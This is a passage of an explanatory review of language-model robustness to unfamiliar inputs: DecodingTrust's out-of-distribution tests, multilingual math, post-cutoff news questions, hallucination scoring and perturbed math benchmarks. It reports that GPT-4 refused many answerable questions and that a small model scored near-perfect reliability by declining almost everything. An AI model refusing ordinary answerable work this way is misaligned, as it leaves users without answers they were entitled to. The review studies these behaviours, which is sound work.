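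For GPT-3.5, the examples closed only part of the gap. With matching examples, it labelled 74.20 percent of the Shakespearean reviews correctly, compared with 90.67 percent of the original reviews with plain examples. A user who expects unusual text could therefore improve the model's answers by adding a few similar examples, which would lengthen the prompt, but the answers would probably still be less accurate than those on ordinary text.

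### Demonstrations on another subject

In the second demonstration test, the examples differed from the test questions in subject. The test used 855 multiple-choice questions about events in 2020 from RealtimeQA, a collection of news quizzes. One asks what substance NASA wanted to buy to encourage private companies to explore space. Five solved questions came before each test question, from one of five sources:

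- RealtimeQA itself, using news questions from January 2021.
- Global facts, such as the share of Germans who thought relations with the United States were good.
- US foreign policy, such as what drives it according to Marxists.
- Moral scenarios, in which the model decides which of two actions is clearly wrong.
- Machine learning, such as which of four methods is not supervised.

The last four come from MMLU. The global facts questions are fairly close to a news quiz, but the machine learning and moral scenarios questions are far from one.

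GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so Wang and colleagues reported three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly. The refusal rate is the share that it declined to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Meaningful accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions it did answer. If a model faces N questions, refuses R and gets C right, its accuracy is C/N, which is the same as (N − R)/N × C/(N − R). Therefore:

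accuracy = (1 − refusal rate) × meaningful accuracy

For GPT-3.5 without demonstrations, this gives (1 − 0.1591) × 0.8734 = 0.7344, which matches its reported accuracy of 73.45 percent apart from rounding. All three figures depend on how willing a model is to answer, so none of them alone shows how much it knows. The table gives averages over three trials for every row with demonstrations, in percent:

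| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 refusal rate | GPT-3.5 meaningful accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 refusal rate | GPT-4 meaningful accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.91 | 87.34 | 73.45 | 14.74 | 90.81 | 77.43 |
| News | 1.29 | 73.03 | 72.09 | 5.58 | 89.47 | 84.41 |
| Global facts | 6.35 | 72.52 | 67.91 | 3.51 | 88.21 | 85.11 |
| Foreign policy | 7.95 | 73.92 | 68.03 | 16.53 | 92.95 | 77.58 |
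| Moral scenarios | 7.76 | 70.46 | 64.99 | 15.48 | 90.34 | 76.35 |
| Machine learning | 15.67 | 75.38 | 63.55 | 19.38 | 92.65 | 74.66 |

The news demonstrations cut GPT-3.5's refusals from 136 of the 855 questions to about 11, but its accuracy fell slightly. It answered 125 more questions and got about 12 fewer right, so its wrong answers rose from 91 to about 228. Accuracy alone would not show most of this change, because refusals and wrong answers both count as incorrect.

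A lower refusal rate tends to reduce meaningful accuracy, because a model is likely to have declined the questions it found hardest. But this explains only part of GPT-3.5's fall from 87 to 73 percent. Each question had four options, so random guesses on the 125 extra questions it answered would have produced about 31 right answers. If the model had also kept all its earlier right answers, its meaningful accuracy would have fallen only to 78 percent, so it probably also did worse on questions it had previously answered correctly.

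With the machine-learning demonstrations, GPT-3.5 refused about as often as before but got some 85 fewer questions right, and its meaningful accuracy fell by 12 points. A change in caution cannot explain this drop, because the demonstrations made the answers themselves worse.

GPT-4 benefited from demonstrations close to the task. With news demonstrations, it answered about 78 more questions and got about 60 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, it got roughly three quarters of the newly answered questions right, so it had been too cautious in declining them before. Demonstrations from more distant subjects left its accuracy about the same or lowered it slightly.

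In both models, refusals were rarest after news or global-facts demonstrations and most common after machine-learning ones. Every demonstration ends with an answer, so the models may have treated demonstrations that resembled the test question as a sign that it also called for an answer. That would explain why machine-learning demonstrations, which look least like a news quiz, had little effect on GPT-3.5's refusals.

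In these figures, GPT-4's meaningful accuracy was higher with demonstrations from foreign policy and machine learning than with none, but lower with demonstrations from the other three sources. This does not match Wang and colleagues' conclusion that it was consistently higher with demonstrations. The falls of 1.3 points with news and 0.5 with moral scenarios are about as large as the variation between trials, so they may be due to chance. The 2.6-point fall with global facts is larger than that variation.

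Wang and colleagues also write that GPT-3.5's meaningful accuracy declined by more than 20 percent, but the largest fall, after demonstrations on moral scenarios, was 16.9 points, or 19.3 percent of the starting value. The appendices to the 2024 edition of their study repeat both statements alongside the same figures. The main contrast between the models still holds, since GPT-3.5 lost at least 12 points of meaningful accuracy with every kind of demonstration and GPT-4 never lost more than 3.

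### Rare languages and newer models

Switching to another language is a larger change than rewording an English sentence. Kumar and Mishra list unfamiliar languages and mixtures of languages as a separate challenge from unfamiliar styles. Wang and colleagues accept that a language with little text online can count as a rare style, but they chose to vary style within English because translation tests mostly check whether the meaning comes across.

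Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAMATH*, tested 27 reasoning models on mathematics in 18 underrepresented languages, ranging from Hindi, with about 600 million native speakers, to Lower Sorbian, with about 7,000. The team started from PolyMath, an existing set of 500 problems at four levels of difficulty, and compared the models' scores in the new languages and in four widely used ones. A faithful translation changes a problem's wording but should not change its correct answer.

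In this test, unlike the film-review test, native speakers checked the language, mathematical terms and formulas in the machine translations. Most of them had a postgraduate degree in mathematics or computer science. The team recorded fewer than 10 revisions for Hindi but 500 for Uzbek. Some errors affected only the grammar or the code that displays formulas, but others replaced one thing in a problem with another, which could change the answer. The reviewers also found wrong answers for some of PolyMath's widely used English source problems.

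The score gives more weight to harder problems. If a₁ to a₄ are a model's accuracies from the easiest level to the hardest:

score = (a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) ÷ 15

A model that solved every problem in the two easiest levels and none of the others would score 20 percent. On average, the models scored 2.15 points lower in the underrepresented languages. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish but 4.86 for Chuvash and Amharic. Models tended to score higher in languages with more digital text and better software support (rank correlation 0.646). This is consistent with models doing worse on text that was rare in training, but the team did not measure how much text in each language the models were trained on.

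GPT-5.4 scored 16.2 in the widely used languages and 15.7 in the underrepresented ones, so the change of language made little difference. Smaller models were often less stable. Olmo 3 7B Think, for example, averaged 4.5 in the widely used languages and 1.8 in the underrepresented ones. The developers of this model family kept only English web pages and PDFs for the main stage of training, so there is good reason to call Chuvash or Amharic out-of-distribution for it. The comparison is imperfect, because most of the widely used languages were not English either.

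Small gaps between languages are hard to interpret when scores are this low. Hämmerl and colleagues limited each response to 2,000 tokens, and many models reached the limit before they finished reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its answer in the required format only about a quarter of the time, in both common and rare languages. If a model fails to finish most problems even in common languages, its score can't fall much further in Chuvash. GPT-5.4 allows a better comparison because it always followed the format and used fewer than 400 tokens on average.

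The team also tried to bring the task closer to familiar text by telling the model to reason in English and, separately, by using a translation program to put the problem back into a widely used language. Neither helped most models much. A second translation can introduce new mistakes, so the language may still have been the obstacle. The gap between languages also doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone. PolyMath appeared in 2025, and some of the newer models may have trained on its problems in the widely used languages, which would raise their scores there and make the new languages look harder than they are.

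## What happens when questions concern events after training?

Testers who cannot see a model's training data can still ask about events after its training cutoff, which should be new to the model. For example, text collected up to September 2021 cannot report the events of 2023. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 declined to answer 73 percent of news questions chosen this way, and GPT-3.5 declined 36 percent. Both models also made more mistakes on the questions they did answer than they had on older news. But the method requires questions that nobody could have answered before the cutoff, and these are surprisingly hard to collect.

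### Datasets released after the cutoff

The simplest version of the method selects datasets by release date. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind *DecodingTrust*, tried it in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* in February 2023, a few months after the chatbot's launch. They understood that ChatGPT's training data ran to 2021 and worried that it included older test sets, so they used only datasets released in 2022.

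One dataset held customer reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop. The team kept 331 of the 205,053 reviews, those that were 150 to 160 characters long, and had models label their sentiment. The other, DDXPlus, describes about 1.3 million invented patients. The team drew 100 records at random, translated them from French and turned each into a dialogue between doctor and patient. Models then had to name the most probable disease.

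The answers were scored with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of items given a label for which that label is correct, and recall, R, is the share of items that should have a label that receive it. On the reviews, ChatGPT scored 60.6 out of 100, where random guessing would score 20. That was level with DeBERTa-L, a far smaller model with 435 million parameters. On the diagnoses, ChatGPT scored 20.2, the best of ten models, where guessing would score 4.

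It is hard to tell from these scores whether the data's newness made any difference. Picking one disease from dozens is difficult in any year, and the team ran no matching test on data from before 2021, a comparison they recommend for later work. They also concede that product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects online, so the datasets may not be OOD. A 2022 complaint about a kettle reads much like one from 2019. Yang and colleagues later tested Llama 2 and Mixtral on both datasets and assumed the data were OOD. Those models came out in 2023, so their developers could have collected the same data.

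### News questions from 2020 and 2023

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues instead classified questions by the date of the event and used older events for comparison. Their questions again came from RealtimeQA, which collects about 120 a month from the weekly quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week (*RealTime QA*, 2022). They treated the same 855 questions from 2020 as in-distribution, because several news outlets would have covered the events. The OOD set was all 263 questions from 6 January to 10 March 2023. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021.

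The models answered each set twice, once with the quiz's own options and once with "I don't know" as an extra option. Choosing it counted as a refusal. Ideally, a model would answer most of the 2020 questions, decline most of the 2023 ones, and be right whenever it answered. The table gives the results in percent:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Meaningful accuracy | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
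| 2020 | GPT-3.5 | 73.45 | 87.34 | 15.91 |
| 2020 | GPT-4 | 77.43 | 90.81 | 14.74 |
| 2020, with "I don't know" | GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 81.03 | 13.68 |
| 2020, with "I don't know" | GPT-4 | 60.82 | 96.12 | 36.73 |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 44.49 | 69.23 | 35.74 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 20.15 | 73.61 | 72.62 |
| 2023, with "I don't know" | GPT-3.5 | 32.32 | 65.38 | 50.57 |
| 2023, with "I don't know" | GPT-4 | 9.51 | 86.21 | 88.97 |

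Without the extra option, GPT-4 declined to answer 191 of the 263 questions from 2023, got 53 right, and got 19 wrong. GPT-3.5 declined 94, got 117 right, and got 52 wrong. GPT-4's accuracy over all 263 questions was less than half of GPT-3.5's because it answered far fewer of them, but it was right slightly more often when it did answer.

The "I don't know" option raised GPT-4's meaningful accuracy on the 2023 questions to 86 percent, though on only 29 answers. It also made the model refuse far more questions about events it should have known, with refusals on the 2020 questions rising from 126 to 314. GPT-4 gave 46 fewer wrong answers on those questions but also 142 fewer right ones, losing about three right answers for every mistake it avoided. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

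With the extra option, GPT-3.5 declined slightly fewer of the 2020 questions (117, down from 136), and its wrong answers rose from 91 to 140. Wang and colleagues conclude that the option made GPT-4 more reliable but did not help GPT-3.5 identify uncertain events.

### Old facts in new quizzes

A model that knew nothing about the 2023 questions and guessed among four options would get a quarter of them right. GPT-3.5 was right on 69 percent of those it answered, so it must have been able to work out many of the answers. Suppose it could work out x of the 169 questions it answered and guessed blindly on the rest. Then:

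x + (169 − x) ÷ 4 = 117

This gives x ≈ 100, or well over a third of the OOD set. The estimate is rough, because a model can improve its odds by ruling out one or two options. The models may also have been trained on some text from after their stated cutoff.

Wang and colleagues list four of the 2023 questions that GPT-4 answered correctly. All four were based on recent news, but their answers were not new. Two are about where the historian Carter G. Woodson earned a doctorate and when Beyoncé won her first Grammy, both facts from long before the cutoff. The other two are about yearly events, namely how a Spanish village honours Saint Anthony every January (by riding horses through flames) and which holiday millions of people in India were celebrating in the second week of March (Holi).

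Multiple choice makes such inferences easier. Another sample question, from January 2023, asks which former pope's funeral took place that week. The options are John Paul II, Paul VI, Pius XII and Benedict XVI. A model with no information from after 2021 can still choose Benedict, because the other three had died by 2005.

Some of GPT-4's refusals were therefore probably unnecessary. If it could answer at least as many questions correctly as GPT-3.5, it could have got about 100 right, yet it attempted only 72. A date in the prompt may have caused some of the refusals. One RealtimeQA prompt that Wang and colleagues print opens with "Today is 2021/01/22". If the 2023 prompts also gave the date, GPT-4 could have declined questions because they came from after its cutoff, even if it could have answered them.

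The two sets may also differ in ways unrelated to training; quiz writers might have written harder questions in 2023, for example. *NeoQA* (2025) describes a comparison over a longer period, using 2,208 quiz questions up to September 2024, including 660 that the researchers recovered from archived web pages. Every model's scores fell over time. Because the decline was so consistent, the researchers attribute it mainly to missing knowledge, but they accept that differences between the questions could have contributed. A stronger test would give the same questions to two models that differ only in their training cutoff.

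### A score that rewards refusing

Wang and colleagues later extended *DecodingTrust* to open models and needed one number for each part of the test. For questions about new events, they used a reliability score, in which RR is the refusal rate and MACC is meaningful accuracy:

reliability = RR + (1 − RR) × MACC

The second term is ordinary accuracy, so reliability is the share of questions a model declined plus the share it got right. Put more simply, it is one minus the share it got wrong. For the 2023 questions, the calculation is:

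| Model and options | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3574 + 0.6426 × 0.6923 | 0.8023 |
| GPT-3.5, with "I don't know" | 0.5057 + 0.4943 × 0.6538 | 0.8289 |
| GPT-4 | 0.7262 + 0.2738 × 0.7361 | 0.9278 |
| GPT-4, with "I don't know" | 0.8897 + 0.1103 × 0.8621 | 0.9848 |

The method then averages the scores from the two settings. For GPT-4 this gives 95.63 percent, which matches the published score. For GPT-3.5 it gives 81.56 percent, but the published score is 80.23 percent, which is the score for the standard setting alone.

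A model that declined every question would never be wrong, so it would get the maximum score of 100 percent. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, scored 99.81 percent. It is very unlikely to have known more about early 2023 than GPT-4, so it almost certainly declined nearly every question. When Wang and colleagues gave it questions from 2020 with demonstrations on other subjects, it got 37.90 percent right, while GPT-4 got 78.91 percent.

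Reliability makes up a quarter of the overall OOD score. The other three parts are average accuracy on the altered film reviews, on those reviews with demonstrations in various styles, and on the 2020 news questions with demonstrations from various subjects:

| Model | Altered reviews | Reliability | Reviews with demonstrations | News with demonstrations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 81.12 | 99.81 | 83.77 | 37.90 | 75.65 |
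| GPT-3.5 | 75.01 | 80.23 | 72.09 | 67.00 | 73.58 |
| GPT-4 | 87.91 | 95.63 | 87.74 | 78.91 | 87.55 |

Llama 2 7B Chat ranks above GPT-3.5 only because of the reliability score. On the other three parts, GPT-3.5 averages 71.4 and Llama averages 67.6. Correcting GPT-3.5's reliability score to 81.56 would raise its overall score to 73.9, still below Llama's. The other parts count refusals as errors, so a model that declined every question in the test would score 25 out of 100.

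Testers could instead subtract the refusal rate on the 2020 questions from the rate on the 2023 questions. A model that always or never declined would then score zero. Adding "I don't know" to the standard options lowered GPT-4's difference from 58 to 52 percentage points and raised GPT-3.5's from 20 to 37. By this measure, the extra option helped GPT-3.5 separate old events from new ones but mostly made GPT-4 more cautious about both. The difference doesn't reflect whether the answers were right, so testers would still have to report meaningful accuracy beside it.

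### Tests that renew their questions

The 263 "new" questions no longer test a model on events after training if its training data extend past March 2023. Researchers have therefore built tests that keep adding questions or updating answers.

*OKBench* (2025) presents a fully automated test that users can regenerate on demand, and it compares several earlier approaches. StreamingQA covers 14 years of news, so testers can choose a date and test a model on news from before and after it, but its makers no longer update it. RealtimeQA added about 30 questions a week and depended on outside quiz writers. FreshQA keeps roughly the same 600 questions, and people revise the answers as the world changes. Daily Oracle generates questions about the near future from each day's news, so it measures forecasting more than knowledge of past events.

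FreshQA includes questions whose answers have changed since a model was trained, which news quizzes mostly miss. Asked who holds an office that has since changed hands, a model may give the old name with no sign of doubt because it learned that name in training. Questions about new events may be easier to recognize as unanswerable because they contain unfamiliar names. A model could therefore have a high refusal rate on new events and still give outdated answers to questions that look familiar.

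*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) goes furthest in automating the updates. It pairs each question with a program that finds the answer at the moment of testing, instead of the stored answer used in an ordinary test. For a question about "tomorrow", the program works out the date, opens the relevant website and extracts the value from the page. The same question can therefore have different correct answers on 31 October and 1 November. A redesigned website could break the program or make it return the wrong value.

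A search tool changes what a date-based test measures, because the model can look up events after its cutoff. It has to recognise that it should search, find a suitable page and read it correctly. *RetrievalQA* (2024) uses RealtimeQA questions from October 2023 to January 2024 as examples of questions that need outside information. A high score may come from a good search engine as much as from the model. Testers who want to know how a model handles missing knowledge have to switch search off, even though many people now use models with search on.

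### Guessing on facts of any date

Models may not know old facts either. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models had no search tool, and the prompt told them to answer only if they were confident. Fewer than 2 percent of the questions concerned facts first published in 2025, so the test measures abstention and provides almost no evidence about date shift.

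It uses two measures. With c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions:

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all the questions a model failed to get fully right. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero, but its net score would also be zero, halfway between the worst and best possible scores. That score would still have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original study, because only three gave more right answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues link this to ordinary benchmarks, which give no credit for abstaining and so encourage developers to train models that guess.

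Applying these measures to the 2023 news questions in *DecodingTrust*, without the "I don't know" option, shows how much the choice of score matters:

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 117, 52, 94 | 53, 19, 191 |
| Reliability | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Hallucination rate | 35.6% | 9.0% |
| Net score | 24.7 | 12.9 |

GPT-4 does better on reliability and hallucination rate, but GPT-3.5 has nearly twice the net score. If a right answer earns one point and a refusal earns none, GPT-4 scores higher only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.9 points. Someone looking for quiz answers might prefer GPT-3.5, and someone checking facts before publication would probably prefer GPT-4.

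Models have since learned far more, but many still guess. The best net score in November 2025 was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67. This version omits questions that had become too easy, so the comparison, if anything, understates the improvement. Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score implies that it answered about 12 percent wrong, which is more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

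In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, one generation earlier. Accuracy rose by 4 points, so the model had not just become more reluctant to answer.

Other figures called hallucination rates can be very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent in its launch post, then changed it to 2 percent within hours. These figures come from a different measure, so they do not contradict the 51 percent.

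Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates on the December list, at 4 percent each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8 percent. In September, on the older question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page ranked another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first at 1 percent. Small models have room for fewer facts, so they most likely reached these rates by declining a great many questions, as Llama 2 7B Chat seems to have done in *DecodingTrust*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* partly allows for this by counting accuracy separately in the firm's overall index and giving it twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

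## What happens when the problem itself is changed?

Testers can make a question new to a model without asking about a new event. They can take a type of problem that models usually solve and change its numbers, add a clause, alter a rule, or edit it so that the usual method fails. By 2024, changing only names and numbers lowered the strongest models' scores little or not at all, though many smaller models lost several points. In early 2025, even the strongest models tested lost about 15 points when edits made the usual method fail. Researchers disagree about why scores fall, because a changed problem can be both less familiar and harder.

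### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. In one, James sends a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. To turn this problem into a template, a tester replaces "James" with a slot for any name and the numbers with p pages, f friends and t times a week. The answer becomes p × f × t × 52. With p = 5, f = 3 and t = 2, the answer is 1,560, but the method is the same.

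Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote templates for 100 GSM8K test questions. Each template limits the numbers so that, for example, a division leaves no remainder. A program filled in each template 50 times, which produced 50 sets of 100 variants. The team tested 25 models, giving each one eight demonstrations and asking it to work step by step. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models, including two harder versions of the test:

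| Model | Source items | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

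These results are from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants and GPT-4o hardly changed, although they write that every model did worse. The largest apparent drop, from 50 to 25.6 percent for Gemma 7B, may be a copying error, because the instruction-tuned version of that model has the same variant score despite scoring only 33 percent on the source items.

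Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The new numbers were slightly larger, but the two models the team checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, so harder arithmetic probably explains little of the difference. The team suggests that some models' training data included the GSM8K test questions, which would raise their scores on the original versions.

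Chance is another possible explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that scores varied from set to set, by more than 12 points between the best and worst sets for Gemma 2 9B. They consider this a sign of fragile reasoning. But if a model has accuracy a on n independent questions, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to:

√(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

For a = 0.791 and n = 100, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The team reports 3.0 points for Gemma, so chance could explain the variation between sets.

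The drop in the average needs a separate test. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 variant scores differed from the score on the source items, which they treated as exact, and found that the drop was statistically significant for most models. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in 2025 that the score on 100 source items is also subject to chance and that the test should allow for this. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not statistically significant under those assumptions, but they do not adopt the assumptions themselves.

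The two tests give different results for Gemma's drop of 7.9 points. The drop is enormous by the team's test, but it is about 1.9 standard errors when the test allows for chance in both scores, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. This second test is probably too strict, because it treats the variants as unrelated to the source items. Gemma's score on the source items was 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the variants, which would be unusual if the source items were just another set of 100. The gap was 1.8 standard deviations for o1-preview and less than 0.1 for GPT-4o. Some of the smaller models therefore probably did have trouble with the new numbers, but there is no good evidence that GPT-4o did.

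### Longer problems and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that change the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the answer becomes $24. A second clause, added on top of the first, takes 25 percent off bills above $10, and the answer becomes $18.

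Phi-3.5-mini scored 82.1 percent on the basic variants, 64.8 with one clause added and 44.8 with two. The team argues that accuracy fell faster than the number of reasoning steps rose, as one would expect if the model were searching for similar problems in its training data. This is weak evidence, because the clauses are not equally hard. For instance, the discount applies only if the bill passes a threshold, and the team acknowledges that a clause may add more or less than one step. o1-preview also handled the longer problems well, scoring 94.0 percent with two added clauses, slightly more than on the basic variants.

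Irrelevant clauses hurt the strong models more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause to the prompt made little difference to most models.

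The kiwi problem has only one sensible reading, so the model's answer was plainly a mistake. Other problems are less clear, such as one that asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think it was included because it mattered. School problems rarely include useless facts, and people might make some of the same mistakes. The OpenAI models in the table scored 15 to 32 points lower than on the basic variants they were given, and some of that drop probably came from reasonable misreadings. Testing a group of people on the same problems would show how much.

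### New problems of the same kind

Testers can write new questions instead of altering old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write GSM1k, a parallel test to GSM8K. In a typical new problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the share price that would give a total profit of $24, which is $44.

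The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and used no AI. They produced 2,108 problems. Checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers left 1,205. The team then tested whether the two sets were equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. The new set was no harder for people, and perhaps slightly easier.

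The team tested more than 60 models, using two prompts with different demonstrations and answer formats. The table gives the accuracy with the first prompt, and the change from GSM8K to GSM1k with each:

| Model | GSM8K, % | GSM1k, % | Change, first prompt | Change, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | −6.3 | −3.4 |
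| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, April 2024 | 89.7 | 89.2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Some of the drops depended heavily on the prompt, so a gap of two or three points for a single model means little. The drops were more consistent across whole families of models, including Phi and Mistral. By the middle of 2024, the strongest models did almost as well on new elementary word problems as on published ones.

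To test whether the weaker models had memorised GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the benchmark's test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.36), so contamination probably explains part of the drops. But Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops and assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its training used a second model that scored steps of reasoning, and the team suspects that GSM8K's solution methods leaked through that model. Developers can also bias a model towards a benchmark without training on it, for example by choosing the version that scores best.

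GSM1k is a better test of inflated scores than of OOD robustness, since its problems were designed to be as similar as possible to those in GSM8K. A model that does well on it can solve new problems of a familiar kind, but may still fail when the rules change.

### Familiar tasks under different rules

35 + 48 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The units add up to thirteen, which is one nine plus four, so we write 4 and carry 1. The procedure is the same as in base 10, but a model that has memorised base-10 sums will get the wrong answer.

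Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks with an altered rule of this sort, which they call counterfactual tasks. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, using the same versions of the two OpenAI models as *DecodingTrust*. Each task included a simple check that the model had understood the new rule. For base 9, the check asked which number follows another, such as 18 (the answer is 20). The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

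| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule, accuracy | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
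| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

These results describe models from more than three years ago. In chess, GPT-4 always named the new starting squares correctly but could not reliably apply the new rule when judging openings, where it did barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the changed tasks may also be harder, since base 9 sums have slightly more digits on average. If length were the main cause, base 8 should be harder than base 9, but GPT-4 scored 60.2 percent in base 8 and 74.0 percent in base 16, which needs six extra digit symbols. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while bases 9 and 11 are rare. This pattern is good evidence that familiarity affected the scores, stronger than any single comparison with base 10.

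GPT-4 could also learn the unfamiliar rule from examples in the prompt. Its accuracy in base 9 rose to 67.0 percent with two demonstrations and to 88.4 percent with 16, compared with 99.9 percent in base 10. Most of the gap therefore came from a poor response to the instruction alone, not from a fixed inability to add in base 9.

### Small edits that defeat the usual method

Suppose ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. There are 120 possible groups of three, and in 10 of them all three sit together, so the probability is 1/12. Now suppose the order of presenting matters, so that the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 720 possible orders. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 orders qualify and the probability falls to 1/36. In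 some attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated that all three had to sit together but still answered 1/12, the answer to the first version.

This example comes from Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set drawn from American high-school competitions. They wrote two variants of each. The simple variant can still be solved by the original method, while the hard variant looks almost the same but needs a different and more difficult one. Both have new answers, so a model cannot succeed by reciting the old one. The team tested 18 models without demonstrations or tools, because a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. The table gives the accuracy in percent for six of them:

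| Model | Source items | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The three reasoning models, which scored highest, did about as well on the simple variants as on the source items, but scored 14 to 16 points lower on the hard variants. Huang and colleagues report slightly different drops in their summary because they measure from the simple variants. Since they made the hard variants more difficult on purpose, the drops alone cannot show that the models relied on memory.

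MetaMath, an older model specialised in mathematics, had almost certainly memorised some problems from MATH's public training set, or their solutions. It solved 32 percent of the source items from that set but only 7 percent of their simple variants. On items from the test set, it solved 5 percent of the originals and 8 percent of the simple variants. If the variants had just been harder, its score would have fallen on the test items too.

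For stronger models, Huang and colleagues read wrong answers to hard variants whose easier versions the model had solved. They judged that memory caused 40 percent of these errors by o1-mini and 25 percent of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Typically, the model ignored the edit and solved the original problem. But they read only 20 errors per model, so the 40 percent represents eight cases, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. The mistakes also varied between attempts. In 20 attempts at the seating problem, Claude was right half the time, and less than a third of its mistakes came from solving the original problem.

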